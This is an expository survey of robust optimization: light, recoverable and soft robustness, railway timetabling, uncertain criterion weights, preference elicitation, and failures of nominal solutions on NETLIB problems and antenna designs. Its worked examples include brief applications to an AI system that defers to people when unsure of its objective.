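The cheapest robust column costs 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal one if operators can adjust its settings, and 49% more if they can't. With fixed settings, the column must always run at a reflux ratio that suits the most difficult feed, about twice the nominal ratio.

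Once the settings were readjusted for nominal conditions, the price of robustness in running costs was zero for the more expensive columns. For cheaper columns it was above zero, because better settings couldn't fully make up for the compromises in the design.

The comparison with fixed settings probably overstates the practical benefit, since few operators would run a column without adjusting the controls. The results also come from BASF's process simulator, and the designs are protected only in the 28 scenarios, not for the values between them.

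### Information in time, and room to act on it

All these savings depend on the data arriving before the later decision. Suppose only five of the wholesaler's ten shops have ordered when the lorries leave. If those five want nothing, each of the others may still want 10 pallets, so the wholesaler needs a stock of 50. If nine have ordered, 10 pallets are enough, because the limit on the total determines how much the last shop can want.

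The reports must also be accurate. If each shop's report may be half a pallet too high or too low, the wholesaler needs 19 pallets even when all ten have reported. Delage and Iancu describe how to model this by including the measurement errors in the uncertainty set and letting the rule depend only on the reported values.

In a construction project, even the order in which information arrives can depend on earlier decisions. A manager who pays to speed up one job may learn its true duration before another's. Nemirovski suggests a simpler model in which decisions about a job depend only on the jobs that must finish before it can start. This model can still greatly reduce the reserve time a schedule needs. Suppose 100 jobs follow one another, and each may take up to two days more or less than planned. With fixed start dates, the schedule may need up to 200 days of reserve, two for each job.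 If each job can start when the previous one ends, only the total delay matters. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the earlier table gives a budget of 24.3 for a 1% risk, or about 49 days of reserve.

The later decision must also still be possible. If a late delivery can bring a shop at most 6 pallets, the wholesaler has to send 4 to every shop in advance. The stock for ten shops is then 46 pallets, compared with 10 when late deliveries have no limit. Recoverable robustness builds such limits into the model. They mattered in the distillation study, where Schwientek and colleagues took five nominal designs and let the operators respond as well as possible to each of the 28 scenarios. Depending on the design, between 7 and 15 scenarios had no workable settings.

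The same two conditions apply when the uncertainty is about an AI system's objective. Suppose the admissible value set contains two objectives. One action is worth 5 more than the default under the first objective and 3 less under the second, and another action has the opposite effects. A system that must choose now stays with the default, because each action has a guaranteed gain of −3. If it can first ask a person which objective is right, the guaranteed gain is 5 minus whatever value is lost by asking. This requires that the person know the answer and give it in time, and that the system do nothing in the meantime that rules out either action.

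## Relaxing the worst case: light, recoverable and soft robustness

Delaying some decisions lets a planner protect against a large uncertainty set with less loss of performance. A planner can also keep the set and relax the requirements that the plan must meet across it. In *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, Roos and Den Hertog attribute much of the method's excess caution to its assumption that every constraint is hard, meaning that a plan may not violate any constraint, even slightly, for any value in the set. Many real constraints are softer. For example, a train that arrives two minutes late violates its timetable but still gets its passengers home.

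A lorry with two kinds of cargo shows how the softer methods differ. Farm crates earn £10 each. They should weigh 25 kg each, but a whole consignment may weigh up to 27.5 kg per crate. Factory crates always weigh 25 kg and earn £9.30 each. The weight limit is still 4,000 kg. The nominal plan carries 160 farm crates and earns £1,600. The strict robust plan must stay within the limit even if every farm crate weighs 27.5 kg. At that weight, factory crates earn more per kilogram, so the plan carries 160 of them and earns £1,488, which makes its price of robustness 7%.

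### Light robustness

Fischetti and Monaci (2009), in *Light Robustness*, start from the price. The planner decides how much of the nominal objective to give up, and the method uses that allowance to reduce violations as far as it can. Suppose the nominal problem minimizes a cost and its best value is z*. For each constraint i, let βᵢ be the margin that full protection would need, and let γᵢ be the part of that margin the plan lacks. The light counterpart is then

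minimize Σ γᵢ, subject to

- Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ bᵢ (the plan works for the nominal data),
- Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ + βᵢ ≤ bᵢ + γᵢ, with γᵢ ≥ 0,
- cost ≤ (1 + δ)z*.

The planner chooses the margins βᵢ and the permitted loss δ. The method guarantees that the plan works for the nominal data and keeps the loss within δ. Beyond that, it only makes the total shortfall as small as δ allows. If δ is large enough to allow full protection, every shortfall γᵢ is zero and the plan is strictly robust.

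With a permitted loss of 5%, the haulier must earn at least £1,520. The light plan carries 46 farm crates and 114 factory crates. If the farm crates are at their heaviest, the lorry is 115 kg over the limit.

The unweighted sum of the shortfalls counts a missing kilogram in one constraint the same as a missing minute in another, so a planner with different kinds of constraints has to weight them. The method also fixes the shortfalls before the data arrive, so it still counts each constraint's worst case separately.

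### Violations that grow with distance

The light plan fills the lorry to exactly 4,000 kg at nominal weights, so it is overweight as soon as the farm crates are even slightly heavy. The globalized robust counterpart, also known as the comprehensive one, avoids this by giving full protection near the nominal data and weaker protection farther away. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski divide the possible data into a normal range and everything beyond it. The constraint must hold throughout the normal range, and outside it

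violation ≤ α × distance from the normal range.

The planner chooses the normal range, the directions in which the data might leave it, a way to measure distance, and the sensitivity α, which can differ between groups of data. If the data can't leave the normal range, the problem reduces to the ordinary robust counterpart.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that this condition splits into two robust constraints. One requires the original constraint to hold in the normal range. The other limits how fast the left side can grow as the data move beyond that range. Suppose the haulier's normal range ends at 26 kg, and the haulier will tolerate 100 kg of overload for each kilogram by which each farm crate exceeds that weight. The first constraint counts each farm crate as 26 kg. The second allows at most 100 farm crates, because 100 crates that each get a kilogram heavier add 100 kg to the load. The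 best plan carries 100 farm crates and 56 factory crates and earns £1,520.80, almost exactly as much as the light plan.

This guarantee covers any crate weight. If the farm crates weigh 30 kg, which is more than the haulier ever expected, the overload is still at most 400 kg.

Soft robustness applies the same idea to probability distributions. With an ordinary ambiguity set, the same guarantee applies to every distribution in the set, however far it is from the nominal one. In *A soft robust model for optimization under ambiguity* (Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown, 2010), the planner instead specifies a family of nested sets, one for each size of permitted shortfall. The expected payoff must meet its requirement for every distribution in the smallest set, but may fall further short in larger sets. The planner's main choice is how fast the sets grow as the permitted shortfall increases.

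Ben-Tal and colleagues tested soft robustness on an asset allocation problem with 25 years of market data. In every case they tried, moving from standard to soft robustness raised the expected return out of sample and made the downside only slightly worse. This seems worthwhile for an investor who can tolerate somewhat worse results in a bad year, but the evidence comes from a single application.

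### Starting from a target or a price

A sensitivity such as α is hard to choose in advance. Robust satisficing, a method developed by Long, Sim and Zhou, makes it the quantity to minimize. The planner sets a target τ for the cost, a little worse than the nominal optimum, and solves

minimize κ, subject to cost ≤ τ + κ × distance from the nominal data, for all possible data.

In the full version, the data are a probability distribution, the cost is an expected cost, and the distance is measured from the distribution of past records. With a single record, the model becomes a special case of the globalized counterpart. The planner doesn't need to choose the size of a set, and a target in pounds is easier to discuss with a manager than a radius. The plan may miss the target once the data differ from the nominal, but by no more than κ for each unit of distance, and no other plan has a smaller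 κ.

The haulier can apply the same principle to the weight limit by setting a target of £1,520 and minimizing the rate at which the overload grows as farm crates get heavier. That rate is the number of farm crates, so the haulier carries as few as the target allows, 46, which gives the light plan again. The two methods agree here because the example has one constraint and one uncertain weight, but they can differ in larger problems.

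Inverse robustness, which the introduction applied to a lorry with one kind of crate, also fixes the price but keeps the strict guarantee:

maximize the size of the set, subject to some plan that costs at most (1 + δ)z* and satisfies every constraint for every member of the set.

The planner chooses δ, the shape of the set and a way to measure its size. With a permitted loss of 5%, the plan is to carry 152 farm crates and no factory crates. This keeps the lorry legal as long as the farm crates weigh no more than 26.3 kg each, and no other plan that earns £1,520 allows heavier farm crates.

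| Plan | Farm crates | Factory crates | Earnings | Overweight once farm crates exceed | Overload at 27.5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 160 | 0 | £1,600 | 25 kg | 400 kg |
| Inverse | 152 | 0 | £1,520 | 26.3 kg | 180 kg |
| Globalized | 100 | 56 | £1,521 | 26 kg | 150 kg |
| Light or satisficing | 46 | 114 | £1,520 | 25 kg | 115 kg |
| Strict | 0 | 160 | £1,488 | never | 0 kg |

The inverse, globalized and light plans all have a price of robustness of about 5%, but they carry different loads. If the police charge the same fine for any overload, the inverse plan is best because it stays legal over the widest range of weights. If the damage grows with the overload, the light plan is best when the crates are at their heaviest, but the globalized plan has a smaller overload than the light plan until the crates reach about 26.9 kg. So a planner who has chosen a price of robustness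 still has to decide whether it matters more how often the plan fails or how badly.

### Recoverable robustness

In *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications*, Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues allow a plan to fail as long as a limited repair can fix it. Their solution, which they call a precaution, pairs a plan x with a recovery algorithm A. For every scenario s in the set, the algorithm must turn x into a plan that works in s. Among such pairs, the planner picks the one whose plan has the best nominal objective.

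The planner must specify the scenarios, the allowed recovery algorithms, and usually a limit on the cost of repair. If the only allowed algorithm leaves the plan unchanged, the result is strict robustness. If there are no limits on recovery, the planner could leave the entire problem until the data arrive. These limits are the main difference from the general adjustable decisions of the previous section.

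Suppose the lorry driver can weigh the load at the depot and leave up to eight crates behind. The best plan now carries 88 farm crates and 72 factory crates and earns £1,549.60, a price of robustness of about 3%. If the farm crates weigh 27.5 kg, the driver unloads eight of them, and the rest of the load weighs exactly 4,000 kg. The haulier then earns £1,469.60, which is less than the strict plan's £1,488.

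The haulier can also choose how many crates the driver may leave behind. Each extra crate allowed frees 27.5 kg in the worst case, which lets the haulier replace 11 factory crates with farm crates and earn another £7.70 when the weights are normal. Liebchen and colleagues handle this choice by adding the limit to the objective with its own price.

Their main application is the railway timetable, where strict robustness performs especially badly. Suppose at most one ride or stop in the whole network can take longer than planned, by up to five minutes. The strict counterpart treats each constraint separately, so it adds five minutes to every ride and every stop. In the simplest recoverable version, the only repair is to delay later trains. No train may leave before its published time, and the model limits both the passengers' total delay and the delay of any single arrival. A fuller version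 also lets trains leave without waiting for connecting passengers, with a penalty for each missed connection.

These models assume that the dispatcher knows all the disturbances before choosing a repair. Real delays appear one at a time, and the best response to them is extremely hard to compute, even in quite restricted models. Liebchen and colleagues therefore suggest simple waiting rules, which the planner optimizes together with the timetable. For example, local trains might wait seven minutes for each other, while high-speed trains wait only two minutes for a local one. Cacchiani (2023) notes in *Introduction to Optimization* that the approach in general allows only limited repairs, because the recovery algorithm has to fit inside the optimization model.

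### What the railways gained

The most detailed figures on the price of robustness come from Fischetti, Salvagnin and Zanette (2007), in *Fast Approaches to Improve the Robustness of a Railway Timetable*. They took timetables for four Italian lines with 33 to 127 trains each, kept the order of the trains, and changed the times to make room for delays. They measured efficiency by the railway's own measure of profit, which falls when trains leave at times their operators didn't ask for or take longer than requested.

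For light robustness, they gave each part of a journey a target buffer large enough to absorb a typical random delay half the time. A missing buffer near the start of a journey counted for more, because a delay there affects every later stop. They compared this with a full stochastic model that minimizes the average delay over 50 scenarios. The table shows each timetable's average total delay on the four lines, in minutes, in 500 simulated test scenarios.

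| Efficiency given up | Light robustness | Full stochastic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,346 | 49,628 |
| 1% | 47,501 | 46,537 |
| 5% | 41,765 | 40,041 |
| 10% | 37,398 | 34,762 |
| 20% | 31,429 | 27,235 |

Giving up 10% of efficiency reduced the delay by about a quarter under light robustness and by 30% under the stochastic model. The first percentage point of efficiency given up removed more than 2,800 minutes of delay, while each point between 10% and 20% removed about 600. For efficiency losses up to 5%, the delay under light robustness was within about 4% of the delay under the stochastic model, and the gap widened at larger losses. Light robustness took about three seconds to compute for all four lines, while the stochastic model took nearly three hours.

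The position of the buffers mattered as well as their total. Planners often add a buffer in proportion to each train's running time. On a sample line, this did about as well as a simplified stochastic model that weighted every part of the journey equally. Over the four lines, that model left 40,448 minutes of delay at a 10% loss, about 3,000 more than light robustness.

These figures depend on the simulation. Fischetti and colleagues had no detailed records of where delays occurred, so they assumed a distribution and spread the delays along each line roughly in proportion to distance. They used the same distribution to design the timetables and to test them, which favours every method that relies on it. The simulation also never cancelled or reordered trains, although a real dispatcher might.

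In its first test on real data, the recoverable approach appears to have protected against delays without reducing capacity. The study, described by Liebchen and colleagues, assigned trains to platforms at Palermo's central station in seven periods of the day. The existing method already used a rule of thumb to discourage tight conflicts between trains, and the recoverable model replaced that rule with a direct calculation of how far delays could spread. Both methods found platforms for the same number of trains, but the recoverable plan reduced the largest delay that could spread through the station by between 14% and 35%. Between 11:00 and 13:30, for example, it fell from 591 minutes to 384. Computing time rose from seven seconds to more than an hour in the worst period.

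Goerigk and Schöbel (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Robustness Concepts for Timetabling*, compared strict, light and recoverable timetables on an intercity network the size of Germany's. They used two kinds of disturbance. In the first, every ride and stop could take up to 30% longer than planned, as in bad weather. In the second, only one ride or stop was delayed, but it could take up to twice as long as planned. The light timetable could add at most 10% to the passengers' total travel time.

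Strict robustness was reasonable for small delays across the whole network. For the single large delay, it added far too much passenger travel time, because it had to plan for every ride and stop to take twice as long. The recoverable timetables added a moderate amount in both cases. For the small delays, the recoverable timetable even had more buffer time on average than the strict one, but it put more of that time on parts of the network with fewer passengers. Goerigk and Schöbel conclude that the right method depends on the kind of disturbance.

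### When a single violation is a disaster

The main objection to all these methods is that a relaxed guarantee may be worth little. A patient who receives a fatal dose is not helped by a plan that minimized the total overdose. In the German test, when Goerigk and Schöbel let small delays affect every ride and stop, the strict timetable's objective value worsened as the delays grew, while the light timetable's stayed the same. Once full protection worsened the objective by more than the 10% allowance, the light timetable could almost never run exactly as published. The likely reason is that minimizing a plain sum puts buffers where they worsen the objective least and leaves some busy rides with none, so when everything runs slow, one of those rides fails.

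But under those small delays, the same timetable needed slightly less total delay on average to become workable than the recoverable timetable did. It almost always failed, but not by much, which is acceptable for a railway because the failures are late trains.

The railway models also keep some constraints strict. In every scenario, a delayed train must still respect its minimum travel time and keep a safe distance from the train ahead, and only punctuality is relaxed. In other problems too, the planner can keep the strict guarantee for constraints where any violation is a disaster, and relax the rest. Recoverable robustness can protect even a critical constraint if the repair is certain to happen before any harm is done, as when the driver unloads crates before leaving the depot. It doesn't help if the driver learns that the lorry is overweight only once it is on a bridge.

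Defenders of the softer methods can also point out that strict robustness guarantees nothing outside its set. Liebchen and colleagues exclude catastrophic events from their scenarios because a published timetable can't reasonably prepare for them. A planner who finds the strict plan too conservative will often shrink the set until the price of robustness is tolerable, and then has no protection outside the smaller set. The globalized counterpart at least limits the damage there. This argument is good when damage comes in degrees, but it fails when the first violation is already the disaster, because limiting further damage is then useless. In that case the planner needs a strict guarantee over a set wide enough to be credible, even if the price of robustness is high.

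The same distinction applies to a set of admissible AI objectives. Suppose an action scores 5 points better than the default under nine objectives and 1 point worse under the tenth. A strict requirement to do no worse than the default under any objective rules the action out, while a soft penalty on uncertain rewards could allow it. Allowing it is reasonable if the loss under the tenth objective is small and people can reverse it. If the action is an irreversible harm under the tenth objective, the score of −1 is misleading, and that objective should remain a hard constraint.

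## Uncertain weights among several criteria

All the methods so far assume that the planner knows what a good outcome is. A council redesigning its bus network may have reliable forecasts for every plan and still be unsure which one it wants, because it can't say exactly how much weight to give faster journeys compared with better coverage or lower costs.

Suppose the council scores each plan by how much it improves speed, coverage and cost compared with today's network. An express plan scores (4, −1, 0), which means much faster journeys, slightly worse coverage and no change in cost. A balanced plan scores (2, 1, 1). Keeping today's network is the default and scores zero on everything. The usual way to compare such plans is a weighted sum,

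w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where x holds the plan's scores and w the importance of each criterion. With weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the express plan scores 1.7 and the balanced plan 1.5. With weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the express plan scores 1.2 and the balanced plan 1.4. The choice depends on a difference that few councillors could defend. Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, makes the general complaint that planners rarely know the weights in advance and find them hard to justify.

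### Protecting against a set of weights

In *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations*, Hu and Mehrotra replace the single list of weights with a set of possible lists, called the weight region, and look for the decision with the best worst-case weighted sum. That decision is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other decision does at least as well on every criterion and better on one.

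The method is meant for groups of experts who disagree. If three councillors each propose a list of weights, the region can contain the three lists and every mixture of them. Including the mixtures doesn't make the method more cautious, because a plan's worst weighted sum always occurs at one of the three original lists.

The weights can come from large language models as well as from people. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) applies Hu and Mehrotra's method to hospital operations using model-generated weights. The weight region is a box based on the spread of those weights.

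A planner with a best estimate can instead allow everything within a chosen distance of it. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) builds such a set around a nominal utility function for a decision-maker who is unsure of that function.

### When only the default is left

The shape of this set makes it easy to calculate when the council has no options left. The bus example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

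Let the weights lie anywhere within distance ρ of w₀ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Any such list is w₀ + e, where the error e has length at most ρ, so the plan scores w₀·x + e·x. The error does the most damage when it points directly away from x, and it then subtracts ρ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Since the default scores zero,

guaranteed gain = w₀·x − ρ‖x‖.

This margin has the same form as the ellipsoid's, with the importance of each criterion in place of the crate weights. An option's gain is positive only when ρ is below w₀·x/‖x‖. The inaction threshold is the largest value of this ratio among the available options.

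For the express plan, the ratio is 1.7/√17, or about 0.41. For the balanced plan, it is 1.5/√6, or about 0.61.

| Radius ρ | Express plan's guaranteed gain | Balanced plan's guaranteed gain | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.50 | Express |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.26 | Express |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.77 | Balanced |
| 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.28 | Balanced |
| 0.65 | −0.98 | −0.09 | Default |

The council switches to the balanced plan at a radius of about 0.12, where the price of robustness rises from zero to 12%. The price stays at 12% until the radius reaches 0.61, then jumps to 100% because the council gives up a plan worth 1.5 at its best estimate and does nothing. A council that watched only the price would get no warning of this jump, but it could see it coming from the guaranteed gain, which falls steadily towards zero.

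After the switch, the guaranteed gain falls more slowly, by 2.45 per unit of radius instead of 4.12. Hu and Mehrotra prove more generally that the best worst-case cost is increasing and concave in the weight region. As the region grows evenly, each step raises this cost by no more than the previous one did, because the planner can move to less exposed options.

Scaling a plan down to half its size halves the guaranteed gain but leaves the threshold unchanged, because the ratio depends only on the proportions between the scores. Better plans can raise the threshold only slightly. The ratio is highest, at 0.616, when the scores are proportional to w₀, as in (5, 3, 2). At that radius, the set includes a council that gives every criterion zero weight, and no plan can benefit that council.

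### Which weights are possible

The set is therefore the wrong shape for this problem. Once ρ exceeds 0.2, it also contains negative weights on cost, which would mean that the council prefers higher costs.

If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the balanced plan gains at least 1 at any radius, because it improves every criterion by at least 1. So the inaction threshold disappears. The express plan's limit rises only from 0.41 to 0.45.

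If the council allows every list of non-negative weights that sum to one, a plan's guaranteed gain is its lowest score, which is −1 for the express plan. Any plan that harms a single criterion fails, however much it improves the others, and a plan that harms none but leaves one unchanged only ties with the default. Similarly, a plan fails for an AI system if it does worse than the default on any one objective in the system's admissible set.

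Weber also allows all such weights but avoids the veto by comparing each plan with the best available one instead of the default. A plan's performance index is the lowest ratio, over all weights, of its weighted sum to the highest weighted sum any plan reaches with the same weights. Weber proves that this equals the plan's lowest ratio on any single criterion, so the council needs to check only three ratios. The method requires scores that aren't negative, so the council first measures each score from the worst one available. The balanced plan then has half the best speed score and matches the best coverage and cost scores. Its index is therefore one half, which means that its weighted sum is at least half the best plan's whatever the weights. The express plan has an index of zero.

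The ratio doesn't depend on units, which Weber considers a major advantage over absolute measures. If the council multiplies its speed scores by ten and divides the weight on speed by ten, the weighted sums at w₀ don't change, but the balanced plan's threshold in the earlier calculation falls from 0.61 to 0.07. A radius is therefore meaningful only once the scales are fixed, and fixing them is even harder when they belong to rival value functions. The ratio does depend on where each scale starts. If someone proposed a plan with a coverage score of −9, the express plan's ratio on coverage would rise from zero to 80%.

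### Several criteria with uncertain outcomes

A council that refuses to set any weights can still discard plans that are worse than another plan on every criterion. This is harder when the outcomes are uncertain too. Suppose plan A has a cost of 10 and a delay of 2 in one scenario, and a cost of 2 and a delay of 10 in another. Plan B has a cost of 9 and a delay of 9 in both scenarios.

Kuroiwa and Lee (2012) take the worst case of each criterion separately. This scores plan A as (10, 10), so it loses to plan B on both criteria, although plan A never has a high cost and a long delay together. Schmidt, Schöbel and Thom (2018) point out that this combined worst case can be far from anything that could happen. The method is too cautious in the same way as the box set.

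*Minmax robustness for multi-objective optimization problems* (Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel, 2014) compares each plan's whole set of outcomes instead. Plan B rules out plan A only if every outcome of B is at least as good, on both criteria, as some outcome of A. Here neither plan rules out the other, so both are robust efficient. This is sensible, because a council that cares equally about cost and delay would much prefer plan A, which averages 6 in either scenario while plan B averages 9.

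*Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* (2013) notes that the ordinary weighted sum can find such plans. The planner picks weights and minimizes the worst-case weighted sum. Equal weights select plan A, but with 90% of the weight on cost, plan A scores 9.2 in its worst scenario and the method selects plan B.

### Sets of utility functions

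A decision-maker's attitude to risk can be as uncertain as the weights. Economists describe this attitude with a utility function, which gives the value the person places on each amount of money, and rank gambles by their average utility. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage consider every utility function that fits what is known about the person, such as which gambles they have preferred and whether they are risk averse. They then choose the option whose lowest average utility across these functions is highest, an approach called preference-robust optimization.

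For example, let the utility of nothing be 0 and that of £100 be 1. An investor known only to be risk averse must choose between a sure £40 and a 55% chance of £100. The gamble has a utility of 0.55, while the sure £40 could have a utility as low as 0.40 if the investor barely minds risk, so the robust choice is the gamble. The investor then says that a sure £30 is better than an even chance of £100, so £30 has a utility of at least 0.5. A risk-averse person's utility rises more slowly as the amount grows, so £40 must have a utility of at least 0.57. The robust choice is now the sure £40, even though the investor never compared it with the gamble.

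*Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) extends the idea to options with several attributes. The model's rankings of 20 new pairs of options came closer to the true ones as it used more of the person's earlier comparisons.

### From answers to a set

Comparison questions can narrow a set of weights in the same way. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) starts with a broad set, such as all non-negative weights that sum to one. If the person prefers option a to option b, then w·a ≥ w·b, and this inequality rules out part of the set.

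Suppose the council says it prefers 2 points of speed to either 1 point of coverage or 1 point on cost. Then 2w₁ ≥ w₂ and 2w₁ ≥ w₃, so speed must have a weight of at least 0.2. This raises the express plan's guaranteed gain from −1 to 0.4, which makes the plan available again.

People also contradict themselves. Vayanos and colleagues therefore loosen each inequality to

w·a ≥ w·b − ε,

and limit the total of all the ε's to a budget Γ. In the bus example, the express plan's guaranteed gain becomes 0.4 − 1.4Γ, so a budget of 0.29 is enough to cancel the benefit of both answers.

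The size of the budget Γ depends on the assumption that each answer contains a random error with standard deviation σ. For 90% confidence over K questions, Γ ≈ 1.81σ√K. This square-root rule also requires the errors to be independent. A questionnaire that always makes speed sound more attractive than it is would produce correlated errors, like the faulty scale, and the budget would be too small.

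Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) instead limit how many answers can be wrong. Vayanos and colleagues consider this too cautious, because it allows for a wrong answer even when the choice was not close. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) assumes that contradictory answers come from preferences that vary from one occasion to the next, not from errors. It maximizes average utility under the worst distribution of those preferences.

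Vayanos and colleagues prove that asking questions doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee if the planner may choose any mixture of the options. In the section on waiting, each of two actions was worth 5 under one objective and −3 under the other, and asking first guaranteed 5, minus whatever was lost by asking. If every mixture of the two objectives is also admissible, a person who weighs them equally gains only 1 from either action, so asking guarantees only 1. A system that can do half of each action gets 1 under every objective without asking. Questions would still help anyone who leans clearly towards one objective, but the guarantee must also hold for someone who weighs them equally.

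### How quickly the questions help

When the options can't be mixed, a few well-chosen questions substantially raise the utility that a recommendation can guarantee. Vayanos and colleagues pick each question to raise the worst-case utility of the final recommendation, assuming the least helpful answer. They tested this on 50 simulated people per data set. The table shows averages over people and data sets, on a scale where 0 is the guarantee before any questions and 1 is the guarantee when the weights are fully known.

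| Questions asked | Chosen to improve the recommendation | Chosen to shrink the set | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

For the person with the lowest guarantee, that guarantee reached 0.62 after one robust question, 0.87 after five and 0.91 after ten. With random questions, it reached 0.54 after ten.

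The middle column comes from an older method that chooses each question to remove as much of the set as possible. After five questions, it did worse than random. A question can remove a large part of the set without changing which option is best. Similarly, the smallest conformal set had a higher worst-case cost than a larger one fitted to the decision.

The robust questions are less impressive by other measures. After ten questions, they led to an option that ranked 4.3 on average among the person's preferences (1 is best), compared with 7 for random questions and 4.0 for a Bayesian method, which updates a probability distribution over the weights. The robust method clearly beat the Bayesian one only for the unluckiest person, who got their 14th-best option instead of their 19th-best.

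Vayanos and colleagues also applied the method to housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. They generated 25 allocation policies and described each by 17 attributes, including how many people would still be housed after a year and how outcomes differed by race, age and gender. This time they chose questions to minimize worst-case regret. After seven questions, the method always found the best policy if the answers were consistent, and one of the top six if they weren't. However, the answers came from simulated people, not housing officials.

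Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the method on 193 online workers. They asked the workers to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 and to compare policies for allocating scarce critical care beds. Each of the 25 policies had 16 attributes, such as life-years saved and survival by age group. Each worker answered ten robust questions and ten random ones, then chose between the two resulting policies.

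The workers disagreed widely, and 128 of them each gave a sequence of answers to the robust questions that no other worker gave. A single set of weights for the whole group would have to be wide enough to include every worker's weights.

The average guaranteed utility was 0.60 with the robust questions and 0.52 with the random ones. About a fifth of the workers had no preference between the final policies, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same one. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the robust questions and 61 chose the policy from the random ones. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is modest given how much better the robust method did in simulation.

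## Computation on standard problems

The first controlled measurements of the price of robustness used standard test problems for optimization software. NETLIB is a public collection of such problems, most of which come from real applications. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took 90 linear programs from it, added small random errors to the data and checked whether the nominal solutions still satisfied the constraints.

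NETLIB doesn't include information on which data are uncertain, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski needed a rule for deciding, which they describe in *Robust optimization* (2002). They treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equation or was a simple fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They assumed all other coefficients, such as 8.598819, were measurements or forecasts accurate to only three or four digits.

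### The damage from small errors

With random errors of 0.01%, 13 of the 90 nominal solutions broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) report in *Robust Optimization* that the violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13 problems and reached 210,000% in the worst, PILOT4.

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.4. In the nominal solution, one term adds 104,958 to this sum and seven others subtract 104,935, which leaves exactly 23.4. If the seven coefficients are all 0.1% too small in size, the sum falls short by about 105, or 450% of the required amount. Independent random errors of up to 0.1% broke the constraint in half of 1,000 trials, and in 18% of all trials the shortfall was more than 150% of the required amount.

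The nominal problem does not penalize such a plan. A linear program usually has its optimum at a corner, where several constraints hold with equality, so a tiny error in the wrong direction breaks one of them. The size of the violation depends on the size of the terms. Large terms that almost cancel do no harm when the data are exact, so the optimum includes them whenever they improve the objective even slightly. In the PILOT4 constraint, the 23.4 left over is about 0.02% of the amounts that cancel, so the plan relies on digits of the coefficients that are probably wrong.

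The robust counterpart removes this weakness because its safety margin grows with the size of each uncertain term, regardless of sign. Two large terms that cancel in the nominal sum both add to the margin. Protecting the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1%, ten times larger than the 0.01% errors that caused the damage, never worsened the objective by more than 1%, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call surprising. Box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets gave similar results.

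MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, states that there is generally no obvious small adjustment that fixes a nominal solution once the true data are known, and that some solutions need a complete redesign. A planner therefore can't count on skipping the protection and patching the solution later.

### An antenna that works only on paper

The antenna in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 survey shows the same failure in a physical design. It has 40 concentric rings, with radii from 0.1 to 4 wavelengths. The designer chooses a weight for each ring, and the antenna's response in any direction is the weighted sum of the rings' responses. The response must be between 0.9 and 1 in directions within 13 degrees of vertical. Subject to that constraint, the designer minimizes the sidelobe level, the largest response at angles up to 70 degrees above the horizon.

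Nobody can set a ring's weight exactly in a physical device. A 0.1% error in the weight has the same effect as a 0.1% error in that ring's coefficient in every constraint, so the robust counterpart can handle it as uncertain data. The two robust designs protect against errors of 0.1%, one with an ellipsoid as its uncertainty set and the other with a box. The table gives each design's sidelobe level without errors and its range over 100 random sets of errors.

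| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Box set | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Errors of 0.1% can produce a sidelobe level of 536 only if the absolute values of the rings' contributions add up to more than 500,000 in some direction. In the nominal design, these contributions cancel to at most 0.018. The robust designs avoid such large contributions, so they also withstand errors 20 times larger than the ones they were built for.

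The price of robustness is about 260% for the ellipsoid and 510% for the box. These percentages overstate the practical loss because they compare the robust designs with a sidelobe level that no real antenna could reach. A sidelobe level of 0.065 is small next to a main beam of at least 0.9.

The price also depends on how the designer measures success. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski minimized the root-mean-square distance from an ideal response instead, the nominal design scored 0.014 and the robust one 0.025, so the price of robustness was about 80%. With errors of 2%, the robust design stayed at about 0.025, while the nominal one scored between 2.9 and 19.6.

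In one example of such a failure, Nemirovski designed a transmitting antenna with ten rings to concentrate its energy in a narrow cone containing 3.4% of all upward directions. Without errors, the nominal design sends 85% of its energy into the cone. With errors of 0.01%, the average share fell to 16%, and in the worst tenth of cases it was 2.2% or less, below the 3.4% that an antenna radiating evenly in all upward directions would send there.

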